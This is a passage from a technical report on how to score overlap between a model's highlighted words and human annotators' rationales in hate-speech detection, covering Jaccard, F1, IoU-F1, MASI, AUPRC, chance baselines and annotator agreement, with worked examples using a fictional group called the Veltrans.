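Many papers report F1 instead, which combines two simpler measures. Precision is the share of the model picks that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the human picks that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as 2s / (|M| + |H|). It follows directly from the Jaccard index:

F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

A Jaccard index of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67, and 0.2 corresponds to 0.33. For a single sentence, the two measures always rank competing sets of picks in the same order, so F1 adds no information. F1 is usually higher for the same picks, which matters when someone compares HCDIR's Jaccard index of 0.5 with an F1 from another paper.

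IoU-F1 has a similar name but works very differently. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human rationales and a common set of measures for them. They thought requiring an exact match between a model's rationale and a person's was probably too harsh, so they borrowed intersection over union, another name for the Jaccard index, from computer vision. A model's rationale counts as a match if its overlap with any of the human rationales is more than 0.5. They then compute F1 from the number of matches, so the size of an overlap affects the score only by determining whether it exceeds 0.5.

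Mathew and colleagues adopted this definition for HateXplain. When the model and the annotators each pick three words, it is as strict as the exact match it was meant to replace, because two shared words give a Jaccard index of exactly 0.5 and a match requires more than 0.5. If such a model found two of the three human picks in each of forty sentences, it would have an average Jaccard index of 0.5 and an IoU-F1 of 0.

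Mathew and colleagues took each model's top five tokens, about the average length of the human rationales. Against a human set of five, three shared tokens give 3/7, or 0.43, which is below the threshold, while four give 4/6, or 0.67, which is above it. This threshold can affect which model ranks higher. They explained several models with LIME, a method that repeatedly alters the text and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. BERT had a higher token F1 than CNN-GRU, an older type of network (0.468 against 0.385), but a lower IoU-F1 (0.118 against 0.167). Which of the two picks words more like people do therefore depends on whether partial matches deserve credit.

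Papers and software also use the names inconsistently. Muscato and colleagues describe IoU-F1 with a threshold in their main text but define it in their appendix as 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), which is ordinary token F1. They report different scores for the same model, 0.539 for IoU-F1 and 0.651 for token F1, so they probably used the threshold. The explanation-testing library ferret has a "token IOU" measure whose code quotes DeYoung and colleagues' definition of overlap but applies no threshold, so its output is the plain Jaccard index. Anyone comparing two published figures needs to check the formula, and sometimes the code, used for each.

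### Sets of different sizes

If one set is larger than the other, the index cannot reach 1. It is highest when the larger set contains every word in the smaller one, and it then equals the smaller set's size divided by the larger's. For example, if one set has three words and the other has five, the index cannot exceed 3/5, or 0.6.

This matters for HCDIR because its printed algorithm keeps five words and its annotators named three. With those numbers, the possible scores for a sentence would be 0, 0.14, 0.33 and 0.6. An average of 0.5 would then be a much stronger result in one respect, because the model would have to include all three human picks in most sentences. For instance, it could include all three in 25 of the forty sentences and two in the other 15. The printed examples have three model picks each, which suggests that the team used three, but the same 0.5 could mean that the model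 usually finds two of the three words or that it usually finds all three plus two extra.

Reporting precision and recall separately shows the effect of the number of words a model highlights. A model that highlights five words, including all three human picks, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.6. A reader can then decide whether two extra highlights are a nuisance or a serious fault. Recall alone is not enough, because a model could get perfect recall by highlighting the entire sentence.

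A model's extra highlights can be correct. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence for the label, from comprehensive ones, which contain all of it. They collected comprehensive markings for some of their test sets because the original annotators had often marked only enough evidence to support the label. If a sentence contains five insults and the instructions allow three marks, a model that highlights all five scores 0.6 against an annotator who marked three of them, even though the model's list is more complete.

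### Combining several annotators

So far, each sentence has had one set of human picks. Three annotators produce three sets, which researchers must turn into one score. Suppose the model picks the words a, b and c, and the annotators pick as follows.

| Annotator | Human picks | Shared with the model | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a, b, d | a, b | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Second | a, c, e | a, c | 2/4 = 0.5 |
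| Third | b, f, g | b | 1/5 = 0.2 |

The average of the three indices is 0.40. Researchers could instead build a majority set from the words that at least two annotators marked. That set contains only a and b, and the model picked both and one other word, so the index is 2/3, or 0.67. Researchers could also pool every word that any annotator marked, which gives seven words, a to g, and an index of 3/7, or 0.43. If they counted only the words that all three annotators marked, the human set would be empty and the index would be 0.

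The scores range from 0.40 to 0.67 even though the model's and annotators' picks are the same in each case. The majority rule gives the highest score because it discards the five words that only one person marked, four of which the model missed. The union keeps those words, for a total of seven, so the model's three picks can score at most 3/7, or 0.43, even though all three are in the union.

Disagreement among the annotators also limits how high the average can go. No set of three words could average more than 0.47 here, and only the first annotator's own set, a, b and d, would reach that. The model's 0.40 is therefore close to the best possible result, although it looks poor on a scale that runs to 1. DeYoung and colleagues use a rule that is more generous in principle, because a match with any one of the human rationales is enough. But the best overlap in this example is 0.5, which fails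 under their threshold.

The right rule for comparing a model with several annotators depends on the claim. Averaging the index over annotators measures how closely the model resembles an individual person, so it suits the claim that a model "performs similarly to humans". The set of words that most annotators picked shows what people agree on, which is closer to what a moderation policy needs, but it may be empty when they disagree. The union of all annotators' picks is useful for finding words that the model highlighted but no annotator picked. Precision is a better measure than the Jaccard index for that purpose, because a model that highlights three of the union's seven words shouldn't be penalized for leaving out the other four.

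Researchers face the same choice when they use human picks to train a model. Tsukamoto and Li, in *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, trained BERT on HateXplain with rationales merged in different ways, then scored each version against the three annotators' separate sets. Token F1 was 0.531 with the words that all three annotators had marked, 0.562 with the words that a majority had marked, and 0.579 with the words that any of them had marked. IoU-F1 hardly moved, from 0.139 to 0.141. They ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the pattern fits the use of a threshold, since a model can find more of the right words without getting many more sentences past 0.5.

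Singh and colleagues don't say how they merged their annotators' picks, so any of these rules could have produced their 0.5. In the seven-word example, the index rounds to 0.4 or 0.7 depending only on how the three annotators' picks are merged.

### Averaging over sentences

The scores for individual sentences then have to be combined into one number, usually their mean. Very different systems can have a mean of 0.5. The table shows three examples, each with forty sentences in which the model and the annotators each pick three words. The pooled index is the total number of shared words across all forty sentences, divided by the total number of words picked by at least one side.

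| Shared words | Mean Jaccard | Mean F1 | Pooled Jaccard | IoU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in all 40 sentences | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One in 25 sentences, three in 15 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| None in 20 sentences, three in 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If a program replaced every highlighted word, the first system would make it miss one of the three marked words in each comment and replace one other word needlessly. The last system would make it replace all the marked words in twenty comments and none in the other twenty. A developer would repair these systems differently, probably starting on the last one by looking for what its twenty failures have in common, but the mean doesn't show which system is which. Reporting the number of sentences at each of the four possible values would show the difference in one line.

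F1 ranks the first system highest and IoU-F1 ranks it lowest. The formula 2J / (1 + J) reliably converts the Jaccard index to F1 only for single sentences. In the table, applying it to the mean Jaccard index of 0.5 gives 0.67, which is the correct mean F1 for the first system but too high for the other two.

Software may average the sentences' scores or pool the counts first. For token F1, ferret can do either. Pooling gives more weight to sentences with more marked words, so a few long, abusive posts can dominate the result.

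If neither the model nor the annotator picks a word, the index is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so these sentences need their own rule. The code in ferret returns 0, which treats agreement that no word stands out as complete disagreement. It could just as easily return 1 or skip the sentence. If eight of forty sentences had no picks from either side, the choice between 0 and 1 would change the mean by 0.2. The problem shouldn't arise when annotators must name three words, but it will when they can highlight freely.

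### Differences that don't change the score

Muscato and colleagues point out that overlap measures like the Jaccard index don't account for some words mattering more than others. Suppose an annotator marks "Send", "back" and "vermin" in the sentence "Send the Veltrans back, they are vermin". A model that picks "vermin", "Veltrans" and "back" scores 0.5. A model that picks "Send", "Veltrans" and "back" also scores 0.5, although it misses "vermin", the only insult in the sentence. The order of the picks doesn't matter either, so a model gets the same score whether it puts "vermin" first or third. In the third Hindi example, missing the word "of" lowers the score as much as missing a slur would.

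Muscato and colleagues also complain that the measures compare tokens and miss equivalent meanings. If a sentence calls the Veltrans "vermin" and then "pests", a person may mark one word and the model the other. The index is then 0, even though both words express the same insult. It is also 0 if the person marks "filthy" and the model picks "vermin" in the phrase "filthy vermin", just as it would be if they had chosen words from opposite ends of the post.

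When a word is repeated, the Jaccard index depends on what counts as the same word. In "Vermin then, vermin now", the annotator might mark the first "vermin" and the model might highlight the second. These picks match perfectly if a program compares lists of words, but not at all if it compares positions in the sentence, as ferret does. Neither method is wrong, but positions matter for a system that replaces words, because it has to replace both occurrences.

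Different forms of a word cause similar trouble when annotators type their picks instead of highlighting them. "Veltran" and "Veltrans" don't match unless the researchers first reduce words to a common stem. Atil and colleagues did this before counting the most frequent toxic words in TRuST, and also merged two spellings of a slur. Censoring can also prevent a match. In Singh and colleagues' third example, the same vulgar word ends in three asterisks in the model's column and two in the human one. Recomputing the index by machine from the printed text would give one shared word instead of two, and an index of 1/6 instead of 2/5. The team presumably compared the uncensored words.

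Finally, the index depends on whether it is counted in words or in the model's tokens, which can be pieces of words. In the worked example, "Veltrans" and "vermin" each consist of two pieces, while "back" and "they" are whole. If the model picks "Veltrans", "vermin" and "back" and the annotator marks "Veltrans", "vermin" and "they", the index is 2/4, or 0.5, counted in words. Counted in pieces, it is 4/6, or 0.67, because each shared word counts twice. Rare words split more often than common ones, so counting pieces gives them extra weight that doesn't reflect the annotator's judgement. HCDIR avoids this by adding up the scores of each word's pieces before it picks words.

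### Two measures that use more of the information

MASI softens the penalty when one set contains the other. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, introduced it for annotation tasks in which each answer is a set of items. It multiplies the Jaccard index by a weight, which is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something that the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. (Passonneau's measure is a distance, so it subtracts the result from 1.)

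Suppose one annotator marks only "vermin" and another marks "vermin" and "Veltrans". Their Jaccard index is 0.5. MASI similarity multiplies this by 2/3, giving 0.33, because one set contains the other and so the two don't contradict each other. Two annotators who each mark three words and share two also have a Jaccard index of 0.5, but MASI multiplies it by 1/3, giving 0.17, because each left out a word the other thought important. Atil and colleagues used MASI to measure agreement on toxic spans, where one set often contains the other because some students marked a word and others the whole sentence.

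MASI would not help with HCDIR's design. One set of three words can't contain a different set of three, so the weight is 1/3 whenever the two sets share some but not all of their words. The four possible values become 0, 0.07, 0.17 and 1, in the same order as before.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses the attribution scores, which the Jaccard index discards. DeYoung and colleagues recommend it for methods that give every token a score. It starts with the highest-scoring word, adds the next highest one at a time, and records precision and recall at each step, so the number of highlighted words doesn't have to be fixed in advance. In the Veltrans sentence, the model ranks the words "vermin", "Veltrans", "back", "Send", "they", "the", "are". The human picks are "Send", "back" and "vermin", and the first four steps are as follows.

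| Words highlighted so far | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| vermin | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| vermin, Veltrans | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| vermin, Veltrans, back | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| vermin, Veltrans, back, Send | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 = 1 |

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 0.76 if straight lines join the points, as in ferret. A perfect ranking, with the three human picks on top, would give 1. If the model had ranked "Send" last instead of fourth, the area would fall to 0.65, while the Jaccard index for the top three words would stay at 0.5. AUPRC therefore distinguishes a model that narrowly misses a word from one that gives it no importance.

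The choice of measure can also change which model appears better. Muscato and colleagues compared about ten training set-ups on HateXplain and found a correlation of 0.01 between IoU-F1 and AUPRC, so a set-up's score on one did not help predict its score on the other. Token F1 correlated more strongly with AUPRC, at 0.50. Ten set-ups are too few for precise figures, but a team that reported only IoU-F1 could easily have chosen a different model from a team that reported only AUPRC.

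Singh and colleagues could have calculated AUPRC from their existing data, using the integrated gradients score for each word and the students' marks as labels. The result would not have depended on whether the system kept three words or five. But AUPRC measures the quality of the whole ranking, while users see only the words above the cut-off. A moderator looking at three highlights in the Veltrans sentence would see the group's name but not "Send", even if "Send" had only just missed third place.

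## How much overlap chance or a word list would produce

Two people who pick words at random from the same sentence will sometimes pick the same ones, and in a short sentence they almost certainly will. Singh and colleagues' index of 0.5 supports their conclusion only if it is well above the chance level, which is the average index of such random picks. When each side picks three words, a reader can calculate this level from the lengths of the sentences.

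### Three blind picks from ten words

Suppose an annotator has marked three words in a ten-word sentence, and a program picks three at random. The program can choose 120 different sets of three (10 × 9 × 8, divided by 6 because the order doesn't matter). To share exactly one word with the annotator, it must pick one of the three marked words (3 ways) and two of the seven unmarked words (21 ways), which gives 3 × 21 = 63 sets. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

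| Shared words | Sets out of 120 | Probability | Jaccard index | Probability × index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0.292 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 63 | 0.525 | 0.2 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.175 | 0.5 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.008 |

The last column adds up to 0.20, which is the chance level for ten words. For a sentence of n words, the probability of sharing s words is

P(s) = C(3, s) × C(n − 3, 3 − s) / C(n, 3)

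where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution, and it also gives the odds in a lottery. The result is the same however the annotator chose the three words, because only one side has to pick at random.

| Words to choose from | Chance level | Probability of sharing two or three words |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.37 | 50% |
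| 9 | 0.23 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 5% |

An average Jaccard index of 0.5 is barely better than chance in five-word sentences but more than five times the chance level in twenty-word sentences. Researchers should calculate the chance level for each sentence and then average the results, because short sentences raise the average more than long ones lower it. If half the sentences have five words and half have twenty, the average chance level is 0.28, but the chance level for a sentence of average length, 12 or 13 words, is only about 0.16.

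Biologists have the same problem when they use the index to test whether two species tend to live in the same places, since two common species will share many sites by chance. Real and Vargas proposed what became the standard chance model in 1996. It assumes that each species occupies half the sites, so the expected index is always 0.33. Mainali, Bewick and colleagues (2017) show in *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* that this makes common species falsely appear to attract each other and rare ones to repel each other. They recommend the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for how common each species is.

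The assumption that each word has a one-half chance of being picked holds for three-word picks only in six-word sentences. In a twenty-word sentence, a model and an annotator who share one of their three words score 0.2. This is below the chance level of 0.33 under that assumption, but twice the real chance level.

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, let the number of picks vary. They prove that if one side marks each word with probability p and the other independently marks each word with probability q, the expected index is pq / (p + q − pq). When both sides mark three words in ten on average (p = q = 0.3), this gives 0.18 instead of 0.20. They warn that hypergeometric methods can misjudge how surprising an overlap is. But when the instructions fix the number of picks in advance, as in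 HCDIR, the count of sets above is exact. Their formula is more useful when annotators choose how many words to highlight.

### Words that nobody picks

These figures assume that every word is equally likely to be picked, but people asked for hateful words rarely choose function words such as "the" and "are". Muscato and colleagues print a sixteen-word HateXplain post about immigration in which three annotators picked six, eight and five words, all from its nine content words. For two random selections of three words each, leaving out the function words nearly doubles the chance level, from 0.12 with all sixteen words in the pool to 0.23 with only those nine.

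The effect is strongest in short sentences. "Send the Veltrans back, they are vermin" has only four content words. If an annotator and a model each mark three of these, they share at least two, so the index can't be lower than 0.5, and random picks average 0.63. For example, an annotator who marks "Send", "back" and "vermin" gets the minimum score of 0.5 against the model's "vermin", "Veltrans" and "back".

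The chance level rises only if both the annotator and the program avoid function words. If the annotator picks only content words but the program picks from the whole sentence, the chance level is the same as if both picked from the whole sentence. HCDIR's model picked "in" in one of its three printed examples, so it does not always avoid function words. Annotators sometimes include them too, especially when they mark phrases, as when the raters for *ToxiSpanSE* marked "what the hell" as a unit.

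The two chance levels therefore test different claims. An explanation that beats random picks from the whole sentence may only be avoiding function words such as "the". If it also beats random picks from the content words, it does better than a program that skips a list of function words and picks at random from the rest. The second test is fairer, because ruling out function words doesn't require a neural network.

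The Hindi posts that Rehman and colleagues annotated average about 19 words. If HCDIR's sentences are similar in length and about half their words are content words, picking words at random would give a Jaccard index of around 0.1 when choosing from the whole sentence and 0.2 when choosing only from content words. Over forty sentences with nine content words each, the average for random picks from the content words would fall between about 0.17 and 0.28 95% of the time. HCDIR's 0.5 is clearly above that range, so the system probably does better than random picking, unless the forty sentences were very short.

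### Subtracting the chance level

A common correction puts the chance level at 0 and perfect overlap at 1:

corrected index = (J − E) / (1 − E)

The chance-corrected index is (J − E) / (1 − E), where J is the observed index and E is the chance level. In a ten-word sentence, an observed index of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.37, which means the picks are 37% of the way from chance to a perfect match. With five words to choose from, the same 0.5 becomes 0.07, and with twenty it becomes 0.45. In the Veltrans sentence, which has four content words, it becomes −0.33, which is below chance.

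Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, study this type of correction in general. Several well-known measures use it, including Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters. Lippitt and colleagues stress that the researcher has to choose both what counts as chance and what counts as the maximum. Choosing between all words and content words is part of deciding what counts as chance.

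The choice of maximum matters when the two sets differ in size. HCDIR's printed algorithm keeps five words, while its annotators named three, so the index can't exceed 0.6. In ten-word sentences, five words picked at random would score an average of 0.25 against the annotators' three. Corrected for chance, an average index of 0.5 becomes 0.33 if the formula uses 1 as the maximum, and 0.72 if it uses 0.6. Using 1 counts the model's two extra words as errors, while using 0.6 accepts them as part of the design. Either can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one a paper uses.

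### How Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance

Krippendorff's alpha is an agreement score for any number of annotators that has a chance correction built in. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and it is negative when annotators agree less than chance would have them do. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

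alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In his simplest example, two observers, Meg and Owen, give each of ten items a 1 or a 0. If the items are the words of a sentence and 1 means "marked", Meg marks the second and ninth words, and Owen marks the first, second, third and sixth. They disagree on four of the ten words, so the observed disagreement is 0.4.

To get the expected disagreement, Krippendorff pools all twenty judgements, six 1s and fourteen 0s. Two judgements drawn at random from this pool differ with probability 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. Meg and Owen agree about six words out of ten, but chance would produce almost all of that agreement. Their Jaccard index of 0.2 is also only slightly above its chance level of 0.17.

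Alpha and the corrected Jaccard index sometimes differ more than this. When two people each mark three words in a ten-word sentence and share two, alpha is 0.55 and the corrected index is 0.37. Alpha falls in proportion to the number of words they disagree about, while the Jaccard index drops from 1 to 0.5 when one of the three picks differs. Alpha also counts as agreement the six words that neither person marked. This doesn't inflate alpha much, because the expected disagreement is lower when most words are unmarked.

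For a whole data set, researchers can join all the sentences into one long list of words. *ToxiSpanSE* did this, producing a list of 84,951 ones and zeros for each of its two raters. The method is convenient, but it can overstate agreement when annotators must mark a fixed number of words per sentence. Suppose two people pick three words at random in each of twenty five-word sentences and twenty twenty-word sentences. Their alpha over the joined list would average about 0.18 rather than 0, because the fixed number makes both of them mark most of the words in every short sentence and few in every long one.

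### The random baseline in HateXplain

Mathew and colleagues compared their annotators with chance in the last paragraph of an appendix. The Jaccard index between pairs of annotators on the same post averaged 0.54. They simulated three annotators by drawing five random tokens from each sentence three times, and the overlap between those draws averaged 0.36. They concluded that the real annotators agreed more than random ones would.

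The conclusion is very likely right, but 0.36 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Posts in the data set average 23.42 tokens, and the same calculation as before gives an expected index of 0.13 for five tokens chosen from 23. The expected index is 0.35 for ten-token posts and 0.40 for nine-token posts, so 0.36 would fit posts of about ten tokens, less than half the reported average. Random variation can't explain the difference if the team used all of the roughly 11,400 hateful and offensive posts, because an average over so many posts hardly varies.

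The paper does not explain the gap, and the following causes are conjecture:

- The team may have split posts into sentences, since the appendix speaks of choosing tokens "from a sentence".
- It may have removed function words first, which could leave about ten words in a typical post.
- The lengths may vary a great deal. If half the posts had six tokens and half had forty, the average would still be 23, but the chance level would be 0.40. Real posts are unlikely to be so sharply divided, so this would probably explain only part of the gap. The average of 23.42 also includes normal posts, which have no highlights, and the hateful and offensive ones may be shorter.
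- The software may have averaged the overlap on marked tokens with the overlap on unmarked ones. For two random sets of five in a 23-token post, this would give 0.39. It would also have inflated the 0.54 for the real annotators.

If the chance level is 0.36, correcting for it lowers the annotators' overlap of 0.54 to 0.28, which suggests fairly weak agreement about which words matter. If the chance level is 0.13, the corrected value is 0.47, which suggests moderate agreement.

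Chance overlap is higher when people highlight phrases instead of scattered tokens. In a 23-token post, two random runs of five consecutive tokens have an expected index of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for two random sets of five scattered tokens, because runs that overlap usually share several tokens. A simulation should therefore use phrases of realistic lengths as well as a realistic number of tokens.

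### Recent scores without a chance level

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, a 2026 study, trained classifiers with HateXplain's human rationales and compared several explanation methods by their overlap with those rationales. Integrated gradients scored 0.21 with a fixed number of highlighted words and 0.28 with a threshold on the attribution scores. With the same two methods of selecting words, LIME scored 0.09 and 0.11, and attention, which uses the weights a network gives to tokens as it processes a text, scored 0.33 and 0.38. The results table has no row for random picks or for a word list.

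These scores are difficult to judge without a chance baseline. The study tried cut-offs from 3 to 25 words, and the chance level depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose the pooled marks of all annotators cover eight words of a 23-word post. Five random words would then average 0.16 and ten would average 0.25, so the 0.21 for integrated gradients could be better or worse than chance. Highlighting the entire post would score 8/23, or 0.35, about the same as attention, although it would explain nothing. A row of scores for random picks with the same cut-off would have shown whether each method beat chance, with almost no extra work.

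Muscato and colleagues trained one of their BERT models on randomly sampled tokens in place of the words that most annotators had marked. On HateXplain, its IoU-F1 was 0.557, slightly higher than the 0.539 of the model trained on the majority's words. On the Portuguese comments of HateBRXplain, it scored only 0.373, against 0.716 for the majority-trained model. The HateXplain result would be less surprising if the random tokens came from words that some annotator had marked rather than from the whole post. The small difference may also be noise. In any case, a high IoU-F1 on HateXplain is weak evidence that a model learned its word choices from the majority's marks.

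### A list of known slurs

Random picks are an easy baseline to beat. A much harder one is a program that highlights every word on a list of slurs and swear words, without using a classifier or analyzing the sentence. If this program matches the annotators as well as the explanation method does, the overlap shows only that both found the slurs.

*ToxiSpanSE* makes such a comparison with a list of 167 words, which combines 85 profanities from earlier work on software reviews with 100 toxic words from another study, minus duplicates. Against the words that human raters had marked in rude review comments, the list had a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.67 and an average F1 of 0.69. The best of five trained neural networks reached an F1 of 0.88. The list's F1 implies an average Jaccard index of at least 0.53, which is above the 0.5 that HCDIR reports for its explanation method.

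The comparison is only suggestive, because rude remarks about code differ from hate speech in Hindi. Programmers' insults may be unusually easy to list, and the team doubts that matching against a list would generalise. The 0.88 also comes from networks that were trained directly on human annotations. Integrated gradients is not trained this way, so it may be less likely to outperform a list.

The three sentences printed in HCDIR allow a rough test of word lists. A short list with only the plain insults and vulgar words would find two of the three human picks in the first sentence, one of three in the second and one of four in the third. If it highlighted nothing else, its Jaccard indices would be 0.67, 0.33 and 0.25, an average of 0.42. A longer list that also had "jihadi" and the whole insult built on "sister" would score 0.67, 0.67 and 0.75, an average of 0.69. The model averages 0.47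 on these sentences. Three sentences are too few to prove anything, and it is easy to write a good list after seeing the answers, but these examples give no sign that the explanation method finds much that a decent list would miss.

A word list should also do well on HateXplain, because Mathew and colleagues used one to find its posts. The three most common content words in the rationales for hateful posts appear in 30% of those posts, and the top three for offensive posts appear in 47% of those. But a list of these six words would include "moslems" and "white", so it would also highlight the names of groups in harmless posts.

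For a fair test, researchers should take the word list from an outside source and finalize it before they look at the annotators' marks. It also needs to include spelling variants and inflected forms, which matter especially in Hindi and in posts whose writers disguise slurs. If the explanation method always highlights three words and the list matches fewer in a post, researchers can add random content words from the post so that both sets are the same size.

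Researchers can also remove the listed words from both sets and compare what is left. If the list contains "vermin", the annotator's remaining words in the Veltrans sentence are "Send" and "back", and the model's are "Veltrans" and "back". They share one word out of three, so the index is 0.33, while two words picked at random from the six remaining would average 0.24. A single sentence can't show whether that difference is real, but over many sentences, an index well above chance would mean that the model and the annotators agree on more than the slurs. This comparison would also give more weight to threats, demands and insinuations, where explanations are most useful to a moderator who has a word list.

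## How much annotators overlap with one another

If HCDIR's model beats chance and a word list, its picks are sensible. Singh and colleagues made the stronger claim that it performs "similarly to humans", which also depends on how much the annotators' picks overlap with one another. The three students form three pairs, so forty sentences would have given 120 comparisons, but the paper reports none.

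### When a model is closer to people than they are to each other

In the earlier example about merging annotators, the model picked a, b and c, and its average overlap with the three annotators was 0.40. The first annotator picked a, b and d, the second picked a, c and e, and the third picked b, f and g. The first shares one word with each of the others, which gives an index of 0.2 for both pairs, and the second and third share none. The annotators' average overlap with one another is therefore 0.13, a third of the model's score.

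*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper on replacing human labellers with language models, notes that there is no universal standard for how high a model should score against people. Its procedure leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or the excluded person better represents the remaining annotators. The procedure was designed for labels but also works for highlighted words.

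| Annotator left out | That person's average overlap with the other two | The model's average overlap with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The model scores higher in all three comparisons. If this held over many sentences, the model's picks would predict what a reader marks better than another reader's picks would. In the example, the model scores higher because it picks popular words. Each of its three words was marked by somebody, and two people marked a and b, whereas every annotator chose at least one word that nobody else did.

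This would not make the model better than people at recognising hate. In a ten-word sentence, random picks have an average Jaccard index of 0.20, so these annotators agree less than they would by chance, and there may be no common judgement for the model to match. The comparison also misses errors that the model and the people share. If they all pick a mild swear word and overlook a threat, their overlap is high.

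*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first of these problems in a related test for labels. For each item, the test replaces one person's label with the model's, then compares agreement in the mixed panel with agreement among the people alone. The paper recommends the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the annotators have too little shared judgement for a model to preserve. If the Jaccard index is used instead of the paper's agreement score, replacing a random annotator with the model raises the average overlap in the example from 0.13 to 0.31. Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 data sets, and in many of the cases where a model passed, it also increased the panel's agreement.

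The model's overlap with annotators can be compared with their overlap with one another only if both are measured the same way. The model scores 0.67 against a merged set of the words that at least two annotators marked, a and b. That score should not be compared with the 0.13 between individuals, because annotators also score higher against the merged set, which their own votes helped form. The three annotators score 0.67, 0.25 and 0.25 against it, an average of 0.39. HCDIR prints one human set per sentence, so its 0.5 may be a score against a merged set. If so, even the students' pairwise overlap would not be quite the right figure to compare it with.

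### Published figures

Other teams have measured how much annotators overlap when they mark hateful or toxic words. Of the data sets below, only *MFTCXplain* (2025) is new to this report. It is a multilingual collection of hate speech in which annotators marked rationales and moral categories.

| Data set | Measured by | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Mathew and colleagues | Average Jaccard index between pairs | 0.54 |
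| HateXplain | Muscato and colleagues | Token-level IoU across annotators | 0.35 |
| HateXplain | Muscato and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha for rationales | 0.49 |
| HateXplain, posts disputed between "hateful" and "offensive" | Muhumuza and colleagues | Average Jaccard index between pairs | 0.57 with the same label, 0.59 with different labels |
| HateBRXplain | Muscato and colleagues | Token-level IoU across annotators | 0.67 |
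| HateBRXplain | Muscato and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha for rationales | 0.62 |
| MFTCXplain, Portuguese part | *MFTCXplain* | Jaccard index for the first rationale | 0.59 |
| TRuST | Atil and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha with MASI | 0.55 |
| SemEval-2021 | Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Average Cohen's kappa between pairs, by character | 0.61 on 35 posts, always above 0.55 on larger samples |

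Muscato and colleagues name HateBRXplain twice in the sentence that gives the two IoU figures. The 0.35 almost certainly belongs to HateXplain, because they list it first elsewhere and it also has the lower alpha.

### Why HateXplain has several figures

The gap between 0.54 and 0.35 is large for the same annotators and the same posts. One possible cause is the number of people compared at once. In the HateXplain post about immigration mentioned earlier, the three annotators' pairwise indices are 0.83, 0.56 and 0.44, an average of 0.61. Dividing the four words that all three marked by the nine that anyone marked gives only 0.44. Muscato and colleagues don't give their formula for three people, so this is a guess. If it is right, their two IoU figures are also hard to compare, because HateBRXplain has only two annotators per comment, and both methods give the same result for two people.

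Alpha is on yet another scale. Suppose every post had 23 tokens and every annotator marked five, which is close to the averages in HateXplain. If two annotators shared three of their five tokens, their Jaccard index would be 0.43, while alpha over many such posts would be about 0.49. A Jaccard index of 0.54 would correspond to an alpha of about 0.62, so the published alpha of 0.49 still suggests less agreement than Mathew and colleagues found. This conversion is rough because real posts vary in length.

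Some of the confusion comes from papers copying the wrong figure. Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 for the labels and mention the overlap in marked words only at the end of an appendix. Schouten and colleagues wrote that HateXplain had no agreement figure for its marked words. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives the label figure of 0.46 as the agreement on rationales, contrasts it with 0.84 for film reviews, and attributes the difference to the subjective nature of hate speech. But the 0.46 measures agreement on labels, and the film-review annotators were checking rationales that a language model had already written rather than marking a clean text themselves.

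The figures for other data sets can mislead in similar ways. Atil and colleagues report their alpha of 0.55 near a kappa of 0.55 from work on the SemEval comments, and describe their agreement as in line with earlier research. The two values match by coincidence. Their alpha uses MASI, which gives a similarity of only 0.17 when two people each mark three words and have two in common. Their alpha probably still reaches 0.55 because the median marked span is one word, so annotators often match exactly.

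The SemEval kappa counts characters, which gives long words more weight. If one person marks "vermin" and another marks both "vermin" and "Veltrans", their Jaccard index is 0.5 by words but 6/14, or 0.43, by characters.

### Why none of them can replace the missing figure

HCDIR's 0.5 isn't directly comparable with the 0.54 from HateXplain, so it doesn't show that the system almost matches human annotators. HateXplain's annotators highlighted as much as they liked in English posts, while Singh and colleagues asked for exactly three words. A three-word requirement might reduce the overlap between annotators, because they fill the last places differently, or increase it, because a short sentence leaves them little choice. A fair comparison needs the same people, sentences and instructions, and only the HCDIR team has those data.

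Overlap between human annotators also changes with training. Rehman and colleagues saw agreement of 61–80% in the first rounds of annotating Hindi, Telugu and English posts, even though the annotators had detailed guidelines. Agreement rose after they held more guidance sessions and had the annotators mark the posts again. A model that highlights the same words throughout could therefore match human agreement before such a session and fall below it afterwards. Researchers who call a model "similar to humans" should state how much training the annotators had together.

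### The same words under different labels

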